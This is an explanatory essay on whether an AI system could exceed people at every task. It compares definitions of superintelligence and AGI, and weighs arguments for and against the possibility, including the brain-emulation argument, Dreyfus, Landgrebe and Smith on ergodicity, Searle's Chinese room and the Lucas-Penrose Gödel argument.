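# Whether AI could exceed people at every task, and how anyone could tell

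## What does it mean to say that an AI exceeds people at every task?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that does far better than people in nearly every kind of mental work. Machines have beaten people at single tasks for decades. Calculators outdo everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs beat the world's best players. AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than the leading scientists can, but it cannot play chess. A much broader claim, the universal claim, is that one system could exceed people at every task. A single task at which some person still does better is enough to refute it.

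Writers on the subject usually qualify the claim that an AI exceeds people at every task. They limit which tasks or which people count, or they require only "virtually all" tasks. A system could therefore meet one definition and fail another.

### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. The definition doesn't cover physical skill. Good used it to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence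 explosion" would follow. His argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, although the definition covers all intellectual activities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual sense. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. Later writers mostly quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2014 definition refers to "humans" rather than "the best human brains", and doesn't specify which humans or whose interest makes a domain count. Both definitions allow a superintelligence to do worse than people at a few things, so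 neither requires it to exceed people at every task.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than exceeding people at every task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties AGI to the labour market, defining it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, treats general intelligence as an abstract notion that isn't defined by human abilities. A claim that AGI has arrived is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker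 says which definition they are using.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, replaced the single threshold with a scale called "Levels of AGI". At Level 1, the lowest level for AI, a system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, it outperforms at least 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, respectively. At Level 5, it outperforms 100% of humans. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold is at Level 5 as a narrow system, and a general system at Level 5 would count as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

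Level 5's 100% refers to people, not tasks. A general system's level depends on its performance on *most* of a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a Level 5 system could beat everybody alive at most of them and still lose at some. Morris and colleagues do not specify the share of tasks required, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, partly because individual people have general intelligence even though their abilities vary across tasks.

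A second group at Google DeepMind has since proposed a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and reserves "ASI" for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that companies and the scientific community do some things much worse than one human brain does; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A group is therefore not automatically harder to exceed than a person, but under this definition it is at least as hard, because it can always rely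 on its best member.

| Definition | Tasks | People | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all intellectual activities | any individual, however clever | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains of interest | "humans", not specified | "greatly exceeds" |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | 100% of humans | any |
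| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | large collectives of experts | reliably better, and about ten times faster |

### Which tasks, which people, on what terms

Most of these definitions cover only mental work. Morris and colleagues argue that physical ability makes a system more general but that an AGI does not need it. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen, which requires a robot body. An AI that outdid every chemist but could not cook might well meet Good's definition, yet it would not exceed people at every task.

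Read literally, "every task" also includes some tasks that the definitions barely cover. Some must be done by a human, such as giving one's own testimony as a human witness, so no machine could exceed people at them. Morris and colleagues also mention skills that an ASI might have and humans lack, such as communicating with animals and decoding thoughts from brain signals. A system that could do something no human can do would outperform all humans at that task.

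The choice of people to compare an AI with, called the reference class, matters just as much. Researchers at Google DeepMind alone have proposed several. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system that writes exactly as well as the median fluent writer would therefore rank well above the median in a sample that includes people who write no English.

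Neither group of adults contains the best person at each task, except by luck. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but add that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A random sample of a thousand adults, for example, will almost certainly contain no chess grandmaster. A harder test would require the AI to equal or beat the top scorer on every faculty. This comparison comes closest to the claim that AI exceeds people at every task, but a sample supports it least well because, as they note, the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

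Whether an AI exceeds people also depends on the test conditions. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator.

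They also propose measuring speed separately, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. None of the five definitions in the table mentions cost. Suppose an AI needs a million dollars' worth of computing to draft a slightly better contract than a lawyer drafts in an afternoon. The AI exceeds the lawyer on quality but costs far more, and the word "exceeds" alone doesn't specify which measure counts.

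Finally, a definition needs to specify how much better than people the AI must be. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) grades performance within a single domain. A "strongly superhuman" system beats all humans by a significant margin. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. An "optimal" system performs so well that improvement is impossible. The last grade is needed for games like tic-tac-toe, where a person who plays perfectly can always force at least a draw. No AI could therefore meet a standard that required it to beat every person at every task. Yudkowsky instead requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

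### A higher average against a win on every task

A simpler way to allow for ties is to require dominance, which means doing at least as well as the other contestant on every task and better on some. This is slightly weaker than Yudkowsky's requirement, because it also permits a tie at a task like chess, where better play is still possible. It is still far stronger than requiring a higher average, as an invented example shows. Three people and an AI each take three tests, marked out of ten.

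| | Translation | Proof | Diagnosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 |
| AI | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Best person on each test | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The AI has a higher average than anyone. It beats each person on two of the three tests, and it beats the median person, who scores 4, on every test. A company could truthfully advertise any of these results. Yet on every test somebody beats the AI by two marks. It does not dominate Ana, who translates better, or Ben or Chloe. It fails Good's standard on all three tests, and a team that gave each job to its specialist would score 9 on every test.

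Taking an average also means deciding how much each test counts. If translation carries a share *w* of the weight and the other two tests share the rest, Ana's score is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 5*w*, while the AI's stays at 7. Ana is ahead whenever translation counts for more than 60%. Dominance doesn't depend on the weights. An AI with marks of 9, 9 and 10 would at least match the best person under any weighting, and would be ahead under any that gave diagnosis some weight.

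Real systems perform unevenly across tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes to make errors that few people would make in a domain where it otherwise excels. This uneven profile is commonly called "jagged". If the AI scored 10 in translation, 10 in proof and 3 in diagnosis instead of 7 in each, its average would rise from 7 to 7.67. It would then beat the best translator and the best prover, but diagnose worse than all three people. Whether that brings it closer to exceeding people at every task depends on whether one counts the tasks at which it beats everyone or looks for any task at which someone still beats it.

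### The moving human threshold

So far the human scores have stood still. In practice people with better tools and better education do better, so any bar that refers to human performance rises over time. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe another way in which the standard shifts: observers demote an achievement, as they did with chess, once a machine has managed it. There the people have not improved. The judges have changed their minds about what counts.)

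Genewein and colleagues take the first problem to its extreme. If people may use any tool they can make, they could meet any challenge by first inventing a superintelligence and then using it to solve the task. No AI could then exceed people at every task, because anything it achieved would also count as something people can achieve by using it.

Their remedy is to hold the human side of the comparison fixed. They assume that to count as ASI, a system must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. Each group would be roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and would put in hundreds of thousands of person-years. They think such a group would be formidable but could not build a superintelligence first.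 The AI would also have to work at least ten times faster, finishing the decade's work in a year or less.

This blocks the regress, but it also excludes later tools. AlphaFold did not exist in 2010, so the imaginary experts must predict protein structures without it. An AI could in principle meet this standard and still do worse than a present-day laboratory that uses present-day software. It would have exceeded a fixed and very high standard of human ability, which may differ from what people can do at the time of the comparison.

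Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition called "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. The steady-seven AI fails this test because handing the translation to Ana raises the mark from 7 to 9. They rejected the definition because it sets a higher bar, potentially quite a bit higher if people can keep amplifying their abilities through AI. They also thought it could be misunderstood, because even if people could add no further mental work to such a system, it would still take people to use it for results that people find worthwhile.

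### Possible, actual, and established

A reader who has chosen the tasks, the people and the terms still faces three questions: whether a system that exceeds people at every task is possible, whether one exists, and whether anyone could establish that it does.

Whether such a machine is possible, whether one exists, and whether anyone could prove it are separate questions. A sound argument that such a machine is possible would not show that anybody has built one or ever will. A machine might outperform every human expert even though no practicable set of trials could prove it, because the claim covers every task and trials cover only the tasks that somebody thought to set. The claim is easier to disprove for a particular system, since one fair task at which a person reliably does better is enough, although a later system might still satisfy it. If some law of physics or theorem of logic puts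 even one such task permanently out of reach of machines, the claim is false of every system that anyone will ever build, and no testing is needed.

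## Could a machine in principle do everything that people do?

The main argument that a machine could do everything people do starts from the human brain. A brain consists of ordinary matter, and it can translate a poem or diagnose a disease. If one arrangement of matter can do these things, an artificial arrangement should be able to do them too. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. The human brain is a physical system that works according to physical laws.
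2. An artificial system can do whatever a brain does, either by copying how the brain works or by getting equally good results in another way.
3. Human ability is not the highest that a physical system can reach.
4. Therefore an artificial system could match people at every mental task and exceed them at many.

The conclusion stops slightly short of the universal claim. Because of games like tic-tac-toe, it supports dominance rather than a win on every task.

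### The argument from the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be an AI of at least average human intelligence. He calls this the emulation argument. By "machine" he means a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, which is how every other organ appears to work. To "emulate" a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers thinks this is possible because the brain is built up from the smallest physical processes, and a computer can simulate those as closely as one likes.

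One objection is that something non-physical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

He adds a second argument, from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. But the argument has an advantage over emulation because it doesn't require anybody to understand the brain first.

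Both arguments are meant to show that a machine could be as capable as a person, but no person is good at everything. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that no single brain performs every task as well as the best human at that task. The existence of surgeons and novelists proves that matter can do surgery and write novels, but not that one system can do both. Perhaps a brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. A machine that could do any career would then have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more to run.

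AI Impacts answers by treating all human brains together as one system. That system does any task as well as the most proficient person, and each additional task requires only one person's labour, although keeping all of humanity alive requires much more. The earlier team of Ana, Ben and Chloe is a small version of this system. Three machines that each matched one of them could do as well as the team, provided that something sent each test to the right machine. AI Impacts therefore defines "superhuman AI" as a *set* of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some.

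Something can be physically possible even if nobody can make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. This is clearly possible, since it just happened, but nobody may ever be able to reproduce it on purpose. People make new brains by having children, but that doesn't show they can design one. AI Impacts still thinks superhuman AI is very likely feasible. A builder doesn't need to reproduce an exact arrangement of particles, and present systems already do many human-like tasks at some level. The step from physically possible to feasible is the least secure in the argument, because it relies partly on nobody having found an obstacle.

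### Room above the human level

People may already be about as good as possible at some tasks. AI Impacts lists choosing lunch from a menu, writing down a phone number and playing tic-tac-toe. A machine could do these faster or more cheaply, but hardly better. There turned out to be plenty of room to improve on human play in the board game Go. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks are like Go and how many are like ordering lunch.

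There are general reasons to expect that machines could outperform people on a wide range of tasks. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Human brains also evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. A brain has to run on little energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

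Computer components are much faster than those of the brain. According to figures AI Impacts takes from a summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical link travels about a million times faster. But one processor cycle and one firing of a neuron are different amounts of work, so these figures don't show that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person.

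Copying may matter more than speed. Training a second expert surgeon takes years, but Genewein and colleagues note that an operator can get a second expert AI just by copying the first one's program and memory. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments each makes to its internal settings. But Genewein and colleagues also note that biological computation might use less energy, and they cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and give out information only slowly. A machine without that limit might never form such models, or might form very different ones, so an advantage on one task could be a handicap on another.

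None of this guarantees improvement at every task. Chalmers warns that intelligence may correlate more closely with some capacities, such as calculation, than with others, such as wisdom.

The world also limits what intelligence can achieve. Small errors in a weather forecaster's measurements grow over time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts these limits but argues that people are nowhere near them. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence by simulating situations and recognising patterns better than people do.

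Sotala draws on research into human experts, who get better through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters quickly find out whether they were right, and they perform well. Parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get poorer feedback, and in some such fields experienced practitioners do little better than novices. People in those fields may be easy for a machine to beat, but a machine that learned from the same poor feedback would have the same difficulty.

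### Lists of things that machines will never do

Many people have granted that machines can do a great deal but named something they thought no machine would ever do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) collected examples under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People had told him that machines would never have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do anything really new.

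Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were assuming that all machines shared the limits of the ones they had seen, which were ugly, had one narrow purpose each and could store very little. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

Turing also answered some of the claims about what machines can't do. He replied that the claim that they can't make mistakes confuses malfunctions with false conclusions. An idealised machine never departs from its program, but a program that generalises from past cases will sometimes reach a false conclusion. The claim that machines can't do anything new goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing said that machines often surprised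 him, because someone can know a machine's instructions without having worked out everything that follows from them.

Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, including learning from experience and enjoying strawberries. Engineers now build most AI systems by having them learn from examples, so learning from experience is no longer a plausible exception. Enjoying strawberries may still be one, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine enjoys anything.

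*Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a 2017 blog post from the European-funded research project REINS, says it is obvious that computers of the present kind will never write good poems, do philosophy, give psychological advice, mourn, show compassion or understand mathematics. Nine years later, Genewein and colleagues cite AI-generated mathematics that includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. A critic can still say that the systems don't *understand* the mathematics, but that is a different objection from saying that they can't do it.

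REINS also complains that people who expect AI to surpass humans at everything have no argument except that AI keeps improving, but the argument from the brain doesn't depend on any trend. Still, a few failed predictions don't show that every such prediction must fail. Inferring that would be the same hasty generalising that Turing objected to, in the other direction.

### Bodily skill and background understanding

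The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a machine could do everything people do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people rely on bodily skill and on a background understanding of the world that nobody could write down as a set of rules. A cook who smells burning, for example, doesn't consult a list of possible causes.

Studies of experts support this description. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. At first he couldn't explain his decision and attributed it to extrasensory perception. In a later interview, he worked out which of his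 expectations the fire had violated.

Turing had already considered a similar argument. He agreed that no one could write rules of conduct for every situation, even for traffic lights, since a faulty light might show red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that apply to a person's body. The lieutenant followed no rule he could state, but physical laws still governed his brain.

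Dreyfus's argument therefore counts mainly against one way of building AI, in which programmers write out the rules. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of explicit symbols, like a network of simple connected units. Today's neural networks are of that general kind, and they learn patterns that no programmer wrote down.

Part of the objection still holds. If background understanding comes from years of living in a body, a system that has learned only from text may lack some of it. A builder could respond by giving the system a body and letting it practise. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, but bodies are physical systems, just as brains are, so the objection gives no reason to think that it couldn't be.

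### Complex systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most detailed recent case for impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Both are strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul. They argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.

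Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine could not do everything people do because a human being is a complex system in a technical sense. Simon (2023), in a review of their book, explains several features of such systems. A complex system has an energy source that keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing, and so do the states it can be in. It is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later. Scientists can model such systems only in part. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares an AI's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates the weather only partially.

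Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely most on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of one case over a long time equals the average across all possible cases at one time. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Peters that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four results are losses. Over many rounds, a typical player's money is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6), or 0.95, each round, so nearly everyone who keeps playing loses almost all their money even though the average across players keeps rising.

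A machine-learning system learns by reducing its average error on past examples. A low error is a good guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

The gamble, however, is easy to model, as the arithmetic above shows. A process can be non-ergodic and still follow a simple rule that a machine could learn. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are unlike this simple example, so their conclusion depends on a further claim, that human behaviour has no stable pattern of any kind that a machine could use. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, which gets the best possible average result across all computable environments, weighted towards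 simpler ones, without assuming that those environments are ergodic. AIXI is not a practical design, because no computer can run it exactly, but it suggests that acting well doesn't require ergodicity.

A defender of the argument from the brain might reply with the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer, if necessary a quantum one, can simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody could obtain the equations a simulation would need, or the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and its surroundings. They also say that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through events, and would not predict an open environment.

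Their point about measurement is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle. It also narrows their thesis, because they explicitly do not claim that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. The obstacle they describe is that people can't find out enough about the system. Their point about prediction is weaker. A person's brain also follows only one path and can't forecast an open environment, yet the person copes. A simulated brain could cope equally well if it behaved as the original would have.

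In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) rejects the assumption that a machine can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain. In his sense, emulating a system means doing what it does in the same way, while simulating it means only getting the same results. Simulation is enough for most purposes. He also asks why the results would need to be perfect. A self-driving car beats human drivers if it has fewer serious accidents than they do, even if nobody can prove it is safe. He notes that Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly write of "known" or "existing" mathematics, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will invent a kind that works.

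Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model would not be enough, because human thought needs the whole system to be working. They say this is why intoxication or a disorder in one part of the brain can do so much damage. But this shows only that a brain needs its parts, not that a machine needs the same ones. Chess programs beat grandmasters despite having almost nothing in common with a grandmaster's brain. The real disagreement is over whether open-ended tasks, such as long conversations or dealing with unprecedented events, differ from chess in this respect. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to expect machines to have trouble in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that machines must always have more trouble than people, which they would need to show to conclude that machines can't match people.

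Other impossibility arguments, such as those of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, rely on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof and need separate treatment.

### Doing a task without understanding it

The best-known philosophical argument against AI concerns understanding and doesn't bear on most tasks. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to assemble replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything.

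In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle assumes that the room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does. Chalmers therefore sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Searle's argument becomes relevant when success at a task requires an inner state. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Writing a sonnet out of grief is a different task from just writing a sonnet. The same distinction applies to mourning and compassion on the REINS list. A machine might be able to comfort a widow if that means saying things that help her. If it means feeling sorry for her, the machine would have to be able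 to feel, and no record of its performance will show whether it can.

### Tasks that only a human can do

A machine can't do other tasks, such as testifying as a human witness or winning a race that only humans may enter, however able it becomes and whatever it feels. Turing didn't want such cases to affect his comparison. In his imitation game a judge questions a person and a machine in writing, so it doesn't matter that the machine would do badly in a beauty competition or that the person is slower than an aeroplane.

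Tasks defined as requiring a human being refute the literal claim that a machine could do everything people do, but the refutation is too easy. Anyone can take a task that machines do well, such as multiplying two large numbers, and add the words "as a human being". No machine can do the new task, even though machines' abilities haven't changed. Similarly, no person can win a chess tournament that admits only computer programs. If both kinds of task count, neither people nor machines could ever exceed the other at everything, and the question would have a trivial answer.

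It makes more sense to restate the claim to exclude any advantage a person has simply by being human. For example, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding cases in which being human is intrinsically an advantage.

Excluding machines from a role by rule limits them more in some cases than in others. A machine barred from a race loses very little, since it can still be faster than every runner and only can't win the medal. A camera may give a more accurate account of a robbery than a human witness, but a court also wants somebody whom lawyers can question and a judge can punish for lying. That part of a witness's job depends on the law, which could change.

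Keeping your own promise isn't really a task that only humans can do. If Ana has promised to visit her father in hospital, a robot can't keep her promise by going in her place, but neither can any other person, so her advantage over the robot is the same as her advantage over other people. If a machine could make promises, it would have the same advantage in keeping its own.

The most serious case is work that people value because a person did it, which Bostrom discusses in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. Suppose a customer wants a bowl made by a human potter. A machine could make a bowl that nobody can tell from the potter's, but the customer would still not have what she wanted. This exception is more than a matter of wording, and potters may earn their living from preferences like hers. A machine that exceeded people at every task in the restated sense could therefore leave people with work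 that only they can do.

A defender of the restated claim can also exclude too much. If patients prefer a human doctor's advice, he might say that they simply like humans, and dismiss every remaining human success the same way. One way to check is to hide who wrote the advice. If patients still prefer the doctor's, her advantage lies in the advice itself and counts against the machine. If the preference disappears, they preferred her advice because a human wrote it. The check doesn't work for holding a patient's hand during an operation, because the patient may want the human presence itself.

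## Do theorems of logic and computation put some tasks beyond every machine?

Some tasks are impossible for any computer program, however fast the computer or clever the programmer. The two best-known proofs of this kind are Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem. A single counterexample would refute the claim that AI could exceed people at every task, and several writers have tried to get one from these theorems. The counterexample has to be a task that people can do and machines can't.

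### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten stops. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that none does, so anyone who could tell whether the second program stops could settle his conjecture.

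Turing proved by contradiction that no program can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer. Another program, D, could then run H on itself and do the opposite of what H predicts. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

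The theorem rules out a single program that handles all of infinitely many cases, but it doesn't make any particular case impossible. For the Goldbach program, either a trivial program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs for ever" must be correct. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar point about finding mathematical proofs. The task is provably hard as a problem with infinitely many instances, yet automated theorem provers have produced some individual results.

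Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms, or starting assumptions, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to take any consistent system S that includes simple arithmetic and write a sentence G that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in S".

Suppose S proves G. Once sentences and proofs have code numbers, checking a finite proof takes only simple arithmetic, so S could also prove that G has a proof. But G is the statement that G has no proof in S, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

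A second theorem follows from the first. S can reproduce the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two to prove G, which a consistent S can't do. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can do. As Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presents it, the argument has five steps:

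1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions, so somebody could write it down as a formal system.
2. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the ones that this system can prove.
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
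5. Therefore a person can do something that the machine can't, and no machine is a complete model of a mind.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas later explained why he had used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's theorem on the halting problem. He agreed that Turing's is much easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but said that Gödel's gave him something more.

An engineer might respond by adding the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms. Lucas replies that this makes a second machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. The engineer could instead program the machine to keep adding its Gödel sentences forever. But a finite rule would still generate them, so the enlarged system would have another Gödel sentence. Lucas compares this to the fact that for every number there is a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others.

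The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, describe the 1994 version as a proof by contradiction. Suppose somebody wrote down all of human mathematical ability as a formal system, clearly enough for people to find its Gödel sentence. People would see that the sentence is true, but the system couldn't prove it, so it would have left out some of their ability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

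Neither man's conclusion rules out every artificial system. Lucas considers a device so complex that its parts no longer explain what it does, and which gives the right answer to its own Gödel question. He would say that people had created a mind rather than a machine. On Penrose's view, brains do something uncomputable by physical means, so builders who understood the physics might make a device that did the same. If the argument works, it counts only against computers that run programs, which include all present AI systems.

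### Can a person really see that the sentence is true?

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He agreed that any machine must fail at some question, but pointed out that people often answer questions wrongly too. He also thought that a person who correctly answered a question a machine got wrong would have won only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, since another machine might answer it correctly.

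Every machine may have some question it can't answer without there being one question that no machine can answer, just as everyone in a room has a birthday but they needn't all share one. Lucas accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because anyone who believes that the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and Lucas can then look for its Gödel sentence. He is right that people should be compared with one particular machine. The same comparison matters for the universal claim, which says that a *single* system could exceed people at every task. So if a person can see that each machine's Gödel sentence is true, Turing's reply doesn't save the universal claim. The weakest point of Lucas's argument is the assumption that people can do this.

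Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. The mathematician Gerhard Gentzen proved that elementary number theory is consistent, but he had to use reasoning from outside the system, and someone can ask whether that reasoning is consistent in turn.

The requirement is much harder to meet if S is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove, because knowing that S is consistent would then mean knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning is consistent. If people are machines, Gödel's second theorem prevents them from proving this. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Lucas himself says that the informal theory of sets was part of common sense and turned out to contain a contradiction.

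Lucas argues that people may nevertheless assert their own consistency. He says that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs treat it as a mistake and try to remove it. He adds that an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people aren't willing to say just anything. He also argues that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even an unavoidable assumption may be false. A contradiction might also lie so deep in a person's beliefs that she never notices it or draws conclusions from it.

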